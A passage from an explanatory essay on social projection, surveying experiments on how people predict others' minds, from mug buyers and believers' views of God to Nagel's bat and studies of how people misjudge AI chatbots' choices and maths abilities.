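Both groups expected a price difference but underestimated it. In the first experiment, owners overestimated buyers' prices by $1.37, and the true gap between the groups was $3.84. If each group's other evidence was unbiased, the projection weight was about 0.36 for owners and 0.35 for buyers. In the second experiment, both weights were close to 0.45. Some students in the first experiment had recently attended a lecture on the endowment effect that described a nearly identical mug study, but they predicted no better than the rest. In the second experiment, neither a $2 reward for accuracy nor guessing the other group's price before stating one's own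 made a significant difference.

These weights could be misleading, because owners guessed only about buyers and buyers only about owners. If all the students believed that owners ask about $4 for a mug and buyers pay about $3, both groups would have made almost the same errors as in the first experiment without projecting. But among students in the same role, those who valued the mug more also guessed higher prices for the other group, with correlations of about 0.4, which does suggest projection.

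Van Boven and colleagues came closer to isolating projection in a later experiment with 54 "buyer's agents". Each agent had $10 of a buyer's money, made one offer for an owner's mug and kept the change if the owner accepted. The researchers first gave 29 of the agents a mug. These agents offered $6.24 on average, compared with $5.36 for those without a mug. They also guessed higher when asked for the owner's lowest price ($5.35 compared with $4.90), but not significantly so in statistical terms. The experiment is therefore better evidence that owning a mug changes how people treat other owners than that it changes what they predict about them.

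The error cost agents money in an earlier experiment. Twenty-six agents without mugs offered an average of $4.92, and owners accepted only 19% of the offers. The agents earned 75 cents each, but would have earned an average of $2.15 by offering $6.50. In another experiment, agents and owners who failed to reach a deal were more inclined to blame the other person's greed than the endowment effect. Over five rounds with feedback, agents learned to offer nearly enough for one kind of object, but their offers fell back to the original level when they began trading another kind.

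### Imagining oneself in the other role

The agents' mistake seems to have begun with misjudging how they themselves would act as owners. When Van Boven and colleagues asked some of them to imagine owning a mug, those agents thought they would sell it for $5.45. Actual owners in the same experiment wanted $7.38.

In *Changing Places* (2013), Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues therefore divide this kind of judgment into two steps. The judge first predicts how she would react in the other person's situation, then adjusts for differences between them. If she is wrong about her own reaction, she will misjudge the other person even if she knows exactly how much they differ. In the mug experiments, chance decided who owned a mug, so owners and buyers did not differ in character on average. Almost all of the difference between them came from the situation, so they were likely to go wrong in the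 first step.

Unlike the first two mug experiments, *Failures in Forecasting* (Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2023) compares fresh and tired judges who predict the same people. Workers counted symbols in large grids online for pay. After 5 rounds (fresh) or 20 rounds (tired), they said how many more they would do for a bonus. Fresh workers were willing to do 10.6 rounds per dollar and tired workers 6.8. Other participants did the same counting and guessed these figures, earning 50 cents for a close answer.

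People guessed accurately on average when they were as tired or as fresh as the workers they were predicting. Fresh people guessed that tired workers would do 10.2 rounds per dollar, about 50% too many. Some of this error may have come from not yet knowing how tedious the task would become. Tired people whose first guess was about fresh workers said 8.4 rounds per dollar, about 21% too few. Inexperience doesn't explain their error, because they had all been fresh a short time before.

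The most informative result comes from 223 people who made predictions about the fresh workers twice. Their guesses were accurate while they were fresh, but after 15 more rounds they lowered them by about a fifth and became less accurate. Dawes's argument cannot justify this change, because being tired gave them no new information about workers who were not tired.

Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch estimate the projection weight at 0.23 if every extra round is equally unpleasant, and 0.41 if the rounds become steadily worse. Dividing the tired group's error by the gap between fresh and tired workers, as with the mugs, gives 0.57. So the size of the weight is much less certain than its existence. Fresh workers also overestimated how much they would do themselves when tired, but by 30% rather than 50%, so people may project more onto others than onto their own future selves.

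### Perceived and actual difference

So far the weight has stayed the same however different the target is. In practice people project less onto those they consider unlike themselves, as Ames and Iyengar (2004) note. A judge can only respond to the difference she perceives, however, and her error depends on the actual one. If her other evidence is unbiased, the two combine like this:

average error = (weight at the perceived difference) × (actual difference)

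To see what follows, suppose that the weight starts at 0.5 for someone who seems exactly like the judge and falls as the perceived difference, *d*, increases:

*w* = 0.5 × exp(−*d*/20)

Each additional 20 points of perceived difference cuts the weight to 37% of its previous value. The formula is an illustration, and its two numbers do not come from data.

| Actual difference | Perceived difference | Weight | Average error |
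|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.18 | 3.7 |
| 60 | 60 | 0.02 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.30 | 18.2 |

When the judge sees the difference accurately, her error is largest for moderately different people and shrinks for very different ones, because she hardly projects onto them. Projection is riskiest when a very different person seems familiar. In the last row, she treats such a person as nearly identical to herself, and her error is twelve times as large as when she recognises the difference.

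Long marriages may create this kind of false familiarity. In *Older but not wiser*, Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd (2010) asked 38 young couples, together for about two years, and 20 older couples, together for about 41 years, to rate 118 dishes, films and kitchen designs on a four-point scale and predict their partner's ratings. Partners were equally similar in both groups, giving identical ratings to just over a third of the items. But the older people predicted that their partner's rating would match their own 51% of the time, compared with 44% for the younger people. For items on which partners disagreed, the figures were 48% and 37%.

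The older people predicted 36.5% of ratings correctly and the younger people 42.2%. If the older people had always given their own rating, they would have been right about 34% of the time, so even after four decades of marriage their predictions were only slightly more accurate than pure projection. Scheibehenne and colleagues suggest that the older people overestimated how similar their partners were to them. However, they did not measure perceived similarity directly, and the two groups differed in age as well as relationship length.

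Even a short conversation can make people seem more alike than they are. Hodges, Johnsen and Scott (2002) found that students who had talked to each other rated their partner's study habits largely according to their own. The number of bad habits the partner had mentioned made no significant difference to these ratings. The researchers think looking for common ground in conversation made the students overestimate how similar they were.

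People also imagine themselves in another person's place when they can see that the person's experience is foreign to them. Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues asked 139 students to imagine the feelings of a man treated for testicular cancer or a woman whose baby nearly died during birth. On a scale from −3 to +3, women who read about the cancer patient rated how far they had put themselves in his place at 1.27, and men who read about the mother gave a rating of 0.98. Students who read about someone of their own sex gave higher ratings, but both of these scores were still well above the midpoint. About half of all the students could name a similar experience of their own, and one of them cited being angry with a professor over an unfair grade.

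Projecting less doesn't guarantee a good prediction either. In the table's third row, the judge's own answer counts for about 2% of her prediction, so the prediction depends almost entirely on her other evidence, which the illustration assumes to be unbiased. People usually know less about strangers than about those close to them. If her other evidence is 25 points off in the direction of her own answer, her total error is about 26 points, and hardly any of it comes from projection. Most of Hoch's participants projected too much when they predicted the average consumer's attitudes, but many probably also had little other evidence. Their predictions correlated only 0.08 with consumers' actual attitudes, compared with 0.51 for those who predicted their spouses' attitudes.

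## What people do when the other mind is very different

In 2004 the psychologist Daniel Ames proposed that people project onto a person or group that seems broadly similar to them, but rely more on a stereotype, a general belief about what members of a group are like, when the person or group seems dissimilar. If people instead gave their own answers the same weight whoever they were judging, their projection errors would grow in proportion to the difference between judge and target.

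Ames tested the idea on individuals in one set of three studies and on groups in another. In the group studies, people estimated how common various attitudes and qualities were. Ames measured how similar people already felt to a group and also manipulated that feeling. People who felt more similar projected more and stereotyped less, whether or not they belonged to the group. The manipulation is more informative because it changed people's impression of similarity without changing the group, so the impression alone must have changed how much they projected. That impression is very general, and people apply it to particular questions on which it may be a poor guide.

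Other researchers have compared projection onto *ingroups*, the groups a judge belongs to, with projection onto *outgroups*. In a typical study, people rate themselves and then a group on the same list of traits, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings measures projection. *Social Projection to Ingroups and Outgroups* (Robbins and Krueger, 2005) is a meta-analysis of such studies. It covered 48 studies and found an average correlation of 0.46 for ingroups and 0.13 for outgroups, according to *They Cooperate With Us, So They Are Like Me* (Riketta and Sacramento, 2008).

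Projection onto ingroups was strongest when the groups existed only in the laboratory. This makes sense because members have no stereotype of a newly invented group and little to go on except themselves. But they know just as little about the other invented group, and they typically project onto it hardly at all. A lack of other evidence therefore doesn't make people project unless they also see some connection between themselves and the target.

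Projection can also depend on whether two groups cooperate or compete. Riketta and Sacramento asked 49 students in Germany to imagine business workgroups that did one or the other, and a second experiment used the psychology departments of two real universities. In both, people judged the outgroup to be more like themselves when the groups were cooperating. In the second, this was not because cooperation made the two groups seem more alike. In an earlier survey by Riketta, students who saw a lot of conflict between their own subject and business administration described business students as their opposites. Their estimates moved away from their own answers, so their projection weight was in effect negative.

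Some of what these studies measure only looks like projection. Someone who thinks well of everybody will describe both herself and the outgroup as honest and friendly, so the two descriptions will correlate even if she didn't base one on the other. To allow for this, Riketta and Sacramento controlled for how favourable each trait was. The average of 0.13 may partly reflect this general goodwill.

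### What replaces projection

A judge who projects less has to rely more on something else, often a stereotype when judging an outgroup. Suppose a student rates the importance of helping strangers at 70 out of 100. Business students rate it at 60 on average, but she thinks they are selfish and would guess 20 from the stereotype alone. With a projection weight of 0.5, she guesses 45, which is 15 points too low. If she decides that business students are nothing like her and cuts the weight to 0.1, she guesses 25, which is 35 points too low. This change nearly eliminates her projection error but more than doubles her total error.

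If the stereotype had been accurate, she would have done well to trust it. Ames's results show when people switch between projecting their own minds and using stereotypes, but not whether switching makes them more accurate.

People may project too little onto outgroups. Two groups can differ sharply on the attributes that distinguish them, such as how rival parties vote, and still agree on most other things. Nearly everyone prefers kindness to cruelty and dislikes being cheated. Across a representative list of attributes, two groups' answers will therefore usually correlate, and a judge's own answers are some evidence about both. Projection onto outgroups at an average correlation of 0.13 may be weaker than that evidence justifies, though the right figure depends on which attributes are on the list.

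### Believers and God

In *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric*, Epley, Converse and colleagues (2009) found across seven studies that believers projected their own beliefs onto God more than onto other people. If people projected less onto targets that were objectively more different, they would hardly project onto God, whom most believers describe as all-knowing and without a body.

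The first four studies were surveys. According to *Creating God in one's own image* (Yong 2009), the participants were commuters at a Boston railway station, undergraduates, and 1,000 adults from a nationally representative database. They gave their own views on issues such as abortion, the death penalty and the Iraq War, and estimated the views of God, the average American and celebrities including Bill Gates and George W. Bush. In every sample, people's own views matched those they attributed to God more closely than those they attributed to other people.

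This could easily happen without projection. Many believers try to learn what God wants and adopt it, so their views would match God's as they understand them. The researchers tried to limit this by asking people for their own views first, but a believer who took her opinion of abortion from her church years ago would give the same answers in either order.

Two experiments changed people's own views and measured whether their estimates of God's views changed too. In one, 145 volunteers read arguments about affirmative action. Some read a strong case for it and a weak case against it, and the rest read the reverse. Those who read the strong case for it became more supportive, and they also thought God more supportive. In the other, 59 people wrote and performed a speech on the death penalty, arguing either for their own position or against it. Their opinions shifted toward the position they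 had argued, and so did their estimates of God's opinion. According to the 2009 paper, estimates of other people's opinions did not shift as consistently.

The speech experiment is the better evidence. A good argument for affirmative action is also a reason to think that a just God would favour it, so people who read the first set of arguments may have changed their estimates of God's view directly. Someone who writes a speech on an experimenter's instructions learns little about the death penalty and nothing about God from doing so. If her estimate of God's view changes when she gives the speech, it must have changed because her own view did.

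In the last study, 17 people answered similar questions in a brain scanner. The medial prefrontal cortex, a region associated with thinking about oneself, was about equally active when they considered God's views and their own, and less active when they considered the average American's. This fits the other results but adds little to them, because the sample was small and the same region can be active in two tasks that people carry out in different ways.

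Lee Ross, who had named the false consensus effect 35 years earlier, studied the same question in *How Christians Reconcile Their Personal Political Views* (Ross, Lelkes and Russell, 2012). In that study, 474 American Christians placed themselves, and Jesus if he were alive today, on scales from 1 to 100. The table gives the distance between the average liberal and the average conservative.

| Subject | Gap in their own views | Gap in the views they attributed to Jesus | Second gap as a share of the first |
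|---|---|---|---|
| Politics in general | 56.3 | 45.8 | 0.81 |
| Higher taxes on the rich | 44.8 | 42.6 | 0.95 |
| Help for illegal immigrants | 41.7 | 36.8 | 0.88 |
| Same-sex marriage | 54.4 | 45.4 | 0.83 |

The values in the last column are about twice the weight that owners and buyers of mugs gave their own prices, but they probably overstate the projection weight of liberals and conservatives. They would equal that weight if both groups had the same other evidence about Jesus. However, the groups tend to hear different sermons, and some people hold their politics because of what they believe Jesus taught. Both would bring the values closer to 1 without any projection.

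Both sides also admitted to some disagreement with Jesus. Liberals thought he would be more conservative than they were on abortion and same-sex marriage, and conservatives thought he would be more generous to the poor and to immigrants. On the issues each side cared about most, however, people thought Jesus would go further than they did. Liberals thought he would want to do even more for immigrants, and conservatives thought he would be even stricter about abortion. Projection can move an estimate toward the judge's own answer but not past it, so some other belief must have influenced their answers. Ross and colleagues had predicted this result, reasoning that Christians idealise Jesus and know their own failings.

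Pasek, Shackleford and colleagues (2020), in *God Values the Lives of My Out-Group More Than I Do*, found a clearer limit to projection in Fiji, where Christians knew they favoured their own group but did not attribute the preference to God. They heard about a Christian man who comes upon a burning house and can save five children inside, but only by dying himself. When the children were Christian, 64% of answers were that he should save them, compared with 47% when the children were Muslim. When the question was what God would want him to do, the figures were 84% for Christian children and 90% for Muslim children.

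The pattern was much weaker among 384 religious Jews in Israel, who judged whether a Jewish man should save children who were either Jewish or Palestinian. They said he should save the Jewish children 55% of the time and the Palestinian children 24%, and that God would want him to 54% and 29% of the time. Averages for a whole community cannot establish projection, even when they suggest it is almost complete, as these do. People who have all learned the same things about God would give similar answers even if none of them consulted their own opinion.

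### Why God attracts so much projection

Yong reports Epley's explanation that people fall back on their own views because information about God is hard to come by. A person who wonders what Barack Obama thinks can look at his party and his speeches, or ask him. Believers can pray, read scripture or consult a priest, but different denominations do all of this and reach different conclusions. The lack of information must be part of the answer, but it does not explain why people projected more onto God than onto Bill Gates, whose opinions on abortion were also little known. People in laboratory experiments also project very little onto the other group, even though they know nothing about it.

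Perceived similarity helps to explain the difference. God is unlike humans in power and knowledge, but a believer may not see her values as so different from God's, and the survey questions were about values. She also sees herself as on God's side, which resembles the cooperation in Riketta and Sacramento's experiments. She may even forget the differences she accepts in principle, since adults often revert to thinking of God's mind as human-like (Heiphetz, Lane and colleagues, 2018).

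Believers also have a reason to attribute their own views to God that applies to hardly any other target. A believer thinks that God knows the truth about abortion and that her own opinion is true, so she concludes that God agrees with her. The law of iterated expectations supports this reasoning, because when someone else knows more, one's own best estimate is also the best estimate of theirs. A believer can therefore reasonably attribute her considered opinion to God, however different God is from her, but she should not treat God's agreement as a second opinion. If it makes her more confident in her view, and her only evidence for it is that she holds that view, she has counted her own opinion twice.

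These studies provide a lot of evidence about projection but almost none about the errors it causes, because nobody can check the believers' answers. When two believers attribute opposite views to God, at most one can be right, but there is no way to measure how wrong either of them is.

### Guilty dogs

In the sixth century BC the philosopher Xenophanes remarked that if horses had hands, they would draw their gods as horses. The remark illustrates *anthropomorphism*, which means attributing human traits to something that is not human. A person can do this without projecting anything peculiar to herself, just as Xenophanes' horses would all draw the same kind of god. *The faces of God in America* quotes the passage as an early observation of egocentrism in religion, but the believers in the surveys attributed to God their own side in an argument that divided them from other believers.

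The best-known psychological account of anthropomorphism is the three-factor theory, which Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo set out in *On Seeing Human* (2007). The first factor is accessible self-knowledge. People know far more about being human, and about being themselves, than about being anything else, so this knowledge comes to mind first when they try to understand an animal or a machine. They then correct it if they know something more suitable and make the effort to apply it, much as in Epley's model of egocentric anchoring. The other two factors are motives. People want to predict and control their surroundings, and treating a thing as a person gives them a way to do that. They also want company, and something with a human-like mind can provide it.

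A woman comes home to a chewed shoe and finds her dog crouching with its ears back. She would feel guilty in its place, and she has no first-hand knowledge of how dogs feel, so guilt is the explanation that occurs to her. The explanation also seems useful, because it implies that the dog knows it did wrong and may behave better next time. If she lives alone, she may be glad to share the house with a creature that has a conscience. In research following the 2007 paper, Epley and colleagues found that lonelier people were more inclined to describe their pets as thoughtful or sympathetic.

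Alexandra Horowitz tested the guilty look in 2009 with 14 dogs. Each owner forbade the dog to eat a treat and left the room. Horowitz varied whether the dog got to eat it and what the owner was told on returning, which was sometimes false. Owners scolded dogs they believed had disobeyed. The dogs looked no guiltier when they had eaten the treat. They looked guiltier when they were scolded, and guiltiest when they were scolded but had not eaten the treat. The look was a response to an angry owner. Dogs may still feel guilt at times, but this look is not evidence of it.

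The owners' mistake was certainly anthropomorphic, but Horowitz's experiment does not show that it was egocentric. An owner might believe in the guilty look just from hearing other people describe it. To test for projection, a researcher would have to check whether guilt-prone owners see more guilt in the same dogs than owners who rarely feel guilty.

The opposite mistake, which the primatologist Frans de Waal calls *anthropodenial*, is to deny animals what they share with people. He argues that when closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that similar mental processes cause the behaviour. Otherwise evolution would have had to produce the same behaviour twice by different means. This argument applies Hyslop's principle of like causes across species. It supports inferring a chimpanzee's grief from one's own much more strongly than it supports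 inferring a spider's, because humans and chimpanzees inherited so much of their brains from the same ancestors.

Motives can encourage people to deny animals' minds as well as to anthropomorphize them. Brock Bastian and colleagues (2012) asked people to rate the mental capacities of cows and sheep. People credited the animals with less of a mind when told that they would be slaughtered for meat than when told that they would go on grazing. The animals were the same in both cases, so at least one set of ratings was wrong, though the experiment doesn't show which. It isn't always clear when denial is a mistake. Lynne Sneddon found in 2003 that trout with acid injected into their lips rubbed them on the gravel and took about twice as long as other trout to start feeding again, and that morphine reduced these reactions. Many biologists concluded that fish feel pain. Others replied that fish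 lack the brain structures that pain depends on in humans, and that crediting them with pain is an anthropomorphic error.

### Galton's breakfast table

Someone judging the mind of a dog or a trout can at least see that the animal belongs to another species, but Francis Galton found a large difference in people's mental imagery that nobody had noticed. In a study published in 1880, he asked people to think of their breakfast table as they had sat down to it that morning, and to say how bright, well defined and colourful their mental image was.

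Galton first asked scientists he knew to picture their breakfast table, and was astonished when most of them said they had no mental images. They had taken "the mind's eye" for a figure of speech and thought it fanciful of him to take it literally. When he asked people outside science, many said that they saw the table distinctly and in full colour, and they found it odd that he should doubt them. Both groups had always assumed that other people's minds worked like their own. Galton had assumed the same, which is why the scientists' answers surprised him.

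Galton's conclusion that scientists as a class have feeble imagery was itself a hasty generalisation. William Brewer and Marlene Schommer-Aikins repeated the study with modern scientists and reported in 2006 that none of them lacked imagery altogether and few had only weak imagery. They also found that Galton's published data did not support his claim, and suspected that he had relied too heavily on the first replies. Individuals do differ, however. Researchers now use the term *aphantasia* for little or no voluntary visual imagery, and a 2022 study by Dance and colleagues estimated that about 4% of people have it, including a little under 1% who have none. Many people with aphantasia discover only as adults that others mean "picture it" literally.

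In a 2009 post, *Generalizing From One Example*, the blogger Scott Alexander used Galton's findings to illustrate the *typical mind fallacy*, the assumption that everyone's mind works like one's own. He credited both the term and the example to his former professor David Berman. In the error formula, the perceived difference is close to zero and the actual difference may be very large, which produces the biggest projection errors. The usual remedies also fail. Ames's participants projected less when a target seemed unlike them, but a colleague without imagery seems like everyone else. She remembers her breakfast, describes it accurately and uses the same words for remembering as other people do. Years of observing her would not reveal the difference. The only way to find out is to ask her, and most people would think the answer too obvious to ask.

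### Nagel's bat

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel discusses a mind that is plainly different from ours and that we seem unable to imagine. Nagel assumes that bats have experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be a bat. Most bats perceive the world mainly by sonar, sending out high-pitched cries and detecting the echoes. They use sonar much as we use vision, but Nagel sees no reason to suppose that it feels like vision or anything else we experience.

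A person trying to simulate a bat can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in her mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day. Nagel objects that this tells her only what it would be like for *her* to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for a bat. This is the difference between Gordon's two kinds of imagining. With another person, the judge can often get from the first kind to the second by setting aside her own tastes and opinions. That does not help with a bat, because she would need to add an experience she has never had, and she can only draw on experiences she has had.

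Nagel thought that the difficulty of imagining another mind's experience varies. He notes that some blind people detect nearby objects by a kind of sonar, using clicks or the taps of a cane, and that someone who knew what this was like might be able to imagine, very roughly, what a bat's sonar is like. Daniel Dennett goes further, arguing that scientists can learn a great deal about a bat's point of view by finding out what its senses and brain can and cannot distinguish. Nagel would accept those findings but say that they leave out how the echoes seem to the bat. This disagreement matters little for predicting what a bat will do.

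In the 1790s Lazzaro Spallanzani discovered that blinded bats could still fly around obstacles, and the Swiss surgeon Louis Jurine found that bats with plugged ears bumped into things. Few naturalists accepted that bats find their way by hearing. The anatomist Georges Cuvier decided that they must feel obstacles through the skin of their wings, and his view prevailed for more than a century. Cuvier had no experience of sonar to project, so he substituted a sense he did have. Around 1940 Donald Griffin and Robert Galambos showed that bats do navigate by hearing, with equipment that could detect sounds too high for human ears. Zoologists can now predict that a bat closing in on a moth will speed up its cries to well over a hundred a second, but they don't know how the moth seems to the bat.

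## How people misjudge AI by taking humans as the model

Because a chatbot answers questions in ordinary English, it is easier to mistake for a human mind than a bat, whose sonar makes the difference obvious. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on *large language models*, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. People wrote most of that text, but a model won't necessarily make the choices people make or fail at the problems they fail at. Projection errors are largest when a target seems familiar but is very different, so they ought to be large for chatbots.

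*Anthropomorphic projection* means expecting an AI to behave as a typical human would, and *self-projection onto AI* means expecting it to behave as oneself would. The three-factor theory of anthropomorphism allows for both. For example, a woman predicting how a chatbot would invest $100 could start from what most people would do or from what she would do herself. If she is more cautious than most people, these starting points lead her to different predictions.

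### Predicting a chatbot's choices

He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, put both kinds of projection into one formula. Slightly rearranged, it is:

predicted AI choice = *H* + *r* × (*A* − *H*) + *ρ* × (*s* − *H*)

Here *H* is the average human choice, *A* is the AI's actual choice, and *s* is the predictor's own choice. *r* is the share of the real difference between the AI and people that the predictor allows for. Anthropomorphic projection is complete when *r* is 0 and absent when *r* is 1. *ρ* (rho) is the projection weight, as in earlier formulas. A correct prediction needs an *r* of 1 and a *ρ* of 0.

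If people invest $50 on average, the AI invests $90 and the woman would invest $20, she will predict $45 for the AI when *r* is 0.25 and *ρ* is 0.5. Her prediction is $45 too low. Anthropomorphic projection accounts for $30 of the error and self-projection for the other $15.

Self-projection cancels out in an average over many people, because some would invest more than the average and others less. Researchers can therefore estimate *r* from a group's average prediction and *ρ* from the differences between its members.

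In January 2025, He and colleagues had 300 Americans make nine decisions online for small amounts of money. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot had chosen on average when told to decide on behalf of a busy user. They earned ten cents for each prediction within 10% of the right answer. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, though the participants did not know this. One of the decisions was a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does.

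| Decision | People's own average | Their prediction for the chatbot | GPT-4o's average | Projection weight (*ρ*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 tokens on a 35% chance of tripling the stake | 32 | 36 | 12 | 0.37 |
| Bet from 200 tokens on a 50% chance of 2.5 times the stake | 92 | 97 | 123 | 0.44 |
| Tokens wanted in 60 days instead of 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 | 0.46 |
| Gift to a stranger from 100 tokens | 27 | 32 | 49 | 0.35 |
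| Gift from 300 tokens | 80 | 90 | 143 | 0.44 |
| Gift from 100 tokens, doubled for the stranger | 29 | 33 | 64 | 0.49 |
| Gift from 100 tokens, halved for the stranger | 28 | 30 | 39 | 0.38 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.15 |
| Guess at two-thirds of everyone's average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 | 0.40 |

In every row the average prediction is much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. The estimates of *r* run from 0.08 to 0.20, so participants allowed for at most a fifth of the difference. In the first row they allowed for none of it. They thought the chatbot would bet more than they would, and it bet far less. (He and colleagues' measure still gives an *r* of 0.15 there, because it uses only the sizes of the two gaps and not their direction.)

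In the guessing game, people who had no idea what the chatbot would do might have chosen the middle of the scale, which would look just like anthropomorphic projection. That doesn't explain their predictions about gifts, because the chatbot's actual gift from 100 tokens was almost exactly at the middle of the scale and participants still predicted 32. But participants also knew that the chatbot was acting for a user who might keep the tokens, so some may have predicted a small gift because they expected a loyal assistant to be stingy, rather than because they were projecting.

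The size of the error also depends on which chatbot the researchers picked. He and colleagues put the same decisions to three other models. Given 100 tokens, GPT-4o gave away 49 on average, GPT-4o-mini 31, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash none. In five of the 36 comparisons across four models and nine decisions, the average prediction was closer to the model's choice than to people's. GPT-4o might also have chosen differently if the researchers had let it work through the problem before answering.

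The evidence for self-projection does not have this weakness, because all the participants were predicting the same chatbot, and the generous ones had no better reason than the others to expect it to be generous. Participants could have simply repeated the numbers they had given a few minutes earlier, so He and colleagues also asked them to predict the chatbot's gift from 200 tokens, a decision none of them had faced before. Those who had given more in the other gift decisions predicted a larger gift. The amounts they had bet predicted their answers much less well, so they seem to have been projecting their generosity and not just a habit of choosing high numbers.

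Dawes's argument partly excuses this projection. A person's own choice is evidence about people in general, and people in general may be some guide to a chatbot that learned from their writing. The prisoner's dilemma was a yes-or-no choice, so the formula from the urn example applies. A weight of 0.15 would suit someone who was sure the chatbot copied the average person and knew how about four other people had chosen. The other weights, most of them around 0.4, would make sense only if she knew very little about how other people choose.

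In September 2025 He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted other people's choices. Averaged over the nine decisions, the projection weight for the chatbot was 0.87 times the weight for people, but the predictions about people were much more accurate. In the guessing game, the original participants predicted an average of 48.6 for the chatbot, when the true figure was 24.1. The new participants predicted an average of 48.5 for other people, when the true figure was 49.3.

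Experience with AI made little difference. People who used it at least two days a week had a projection weight 0.06 lower than the rest, but that could easily be chance, and their predictions were no more accurate. A modest benefit remains possible, since the data are also consistent with a reduction of up to 0.16. People may learn little about these decisions from ordinary use, because someone who uses a chatbot to write emails never finds out how it would split 100 tokens with a stranger. The software detected 33 participants copying text from the screen, and their errors were about 15% smaller, perhaps because some of them put the questions to a chatbot.

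### When a better AI leaves people worse off

He and colleagues call an AI well *aligned* with a user if it chooses what the user would want. They prove that improving alignment can hurt people who already overestimate how well aligned the AI is.

Suppose a woman must decide how much to give to a charity she knows little about and has no time to research. Everyone who knew the facts would want to give the same amount. Her usual donation would typically miss that amount by $10, while an AI's choice would miss it by $22. She allows for only half of the AI's error (an *r* of 0.5), so she expects it to miss by $11 and sensibly decides for herself. Then the developer improves the AI so that it misses by $18. She now expects it to miss by $9, so she lets it decide, and her donation misses by $18 instead of $10.

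This cannot happen to someone who judges the AI correctly, but it can at any *r* between 0 and 1. At *r* = 0.15, a typical value in the experiment, the woman would hand the decision to any AI that missed by less than about $67.

Self-projection can leave people with unusual preferences better off than people with more ordinary ones. Suppose an AI always chooses what is best for the average person, and two users with a projection weight of 0.4 would each miss their ideal amount by $10 if they decided for themselves. One ideally wants to give $16 more than the average person. She expects the AI to miss by 60% of that, or $9.60, so she uses it and misses by $16. The other wants to give $17 more and expects the AI to miss by $10.20, so she decides for herself and misses by $10.

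These results are about a model of users. Participants in the study by He and colleagues only made predictions and could not delegate anything, so the experiment did not measure how often people lose money this way.

### Problems that are hard for people

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) studied what people expect AI to be able to do. They collected 414 multiple-choice maths problems from international school tests, had adults solve them online, and measured each problem's difficulty for humans by the percentage who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave the same problems to ChatGPT 3.5, which answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the adults. ChatGPT missed roughly one problem in five, regardless of how hard people found the problem.

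Another set of participants each tried ten of the problems and estimated the chance that a randomly chosen adult (222 participants) or ChatGPT (911 participants) had solved them. For each extra percentage point of adults who failed a problem, the estimates fell by 0.65 points for an adult and 0.32 points for ChatGPT. The estimates for ChatGPT should have barely fallen, because its success rate hardly depended on how hard the problems were for people. Participants gave it a chance of about 90% on the easiest problems, which was too high, and 65% on the hardest, which was too low.

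The slope for ChatGPT was half as steep as the slope for people. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute at least some of this gap to participants' belief that ChatGPT was better at maths than people, rather than to weaker projection of human difficulty. A good solver's chances fall more slowly as problems get harder. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about *people*, the slope for people was 0.35, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

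It is less clear whose difficulty the participants were projecting. Someone who had just struggled with a problem may have expected ChatGPT to struggle because she did, or because she thought most people would. Unlike He and colleagues' experiment, the comparison with average difficulty does not separate self-projection from anthropomorphic projection.

Participants also interpreted ChatGPT's answers according to how hard people found the questions. Dreyfuss and Raux showed them its answer to one problem, then let them revise their estimate of how it would do on another, difficult one. A success on a hard problem raised the estimate by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy problem lowered it by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. This would be sensible for a pupil, since a child who cannot add is unlikely to manage algebra. But for ChatGPT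 3.5, a mistake in addition did not predict worse performance than a mistake in algebra did.

People who rank humans and AI on one scale of ability will tend to use AI for everything or for nothing. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with two sets of problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants made 60 practice choices between a person and the AI, and saw each time whether the one they had picked succeeded. They then chose who should solve ten problems of each kind. The best plan was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, which would produce about 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 if the AI were given everything.

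Half of the participants met the AI as "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and gave answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other half met a "black box", which the instructions described without mentioning humans. Of the 59 participants who met Morgan, 34% gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of the 58 who met the black box. The share who found the best plan was 55% with Morgan and 73% with the black box.

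The black box description's effect on finding the best plan is less certain than its effect on overuse. In an earlier sample of 309 people, it reduced overuse but did not help more people find the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that many had misjudged which problems people find hard, so they labelled the two sets of problems "grade school" and "high school" for the later, smaller sample. The description also made people expect less of the AI in general, which could by itself reduce use, but the difference in overuse remained when the researchers controlled for those initial expectations. After the practice round, participants in the black box group who expected the AI to do well on easy problems were no more likely than others to expect it to do well on hard ones. This is fairly good evidence that the description weakened the projection and did not just lower trust.

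In a field experiment on mistakes that look silly, 905 current or expecting parents read real exchanges with Dewey, a parenting website's chatbot that matches each question to one of a set of human-checked answers. Everyone saw three good answers, then two useless ones. Some parents saw mistakes that a human might make, such as advice about where in the car to install a child seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. Others saw mistakes that no human would make, such as answering the same question with advice about baby food brands. Other parents had already rated the two kinds of mistakes as equally useless.

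Confidence in Dewey fell 80% more among people who saw the strange mistakes than among the others. Given a choice between a link to the chatbot and a link to a collection of articles, 39% of them chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of them used it, compared with 3.3% of the others, though that is only about 6 people and 15 people.

Dreyfuss and Raux count this reaction as an error, because most of Dewey's answers are good and its measure of a close match differs from a human's. One might reply that baby food is a poor match for car seats by any standard, and that a parent who knows nothing about the software could reasonably take the mismatch as a sign of bad software. The maths experiment is better evidence of a mistake, because there the researchers measured how well ChatGPT performed.

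### Generalising from one answer to another

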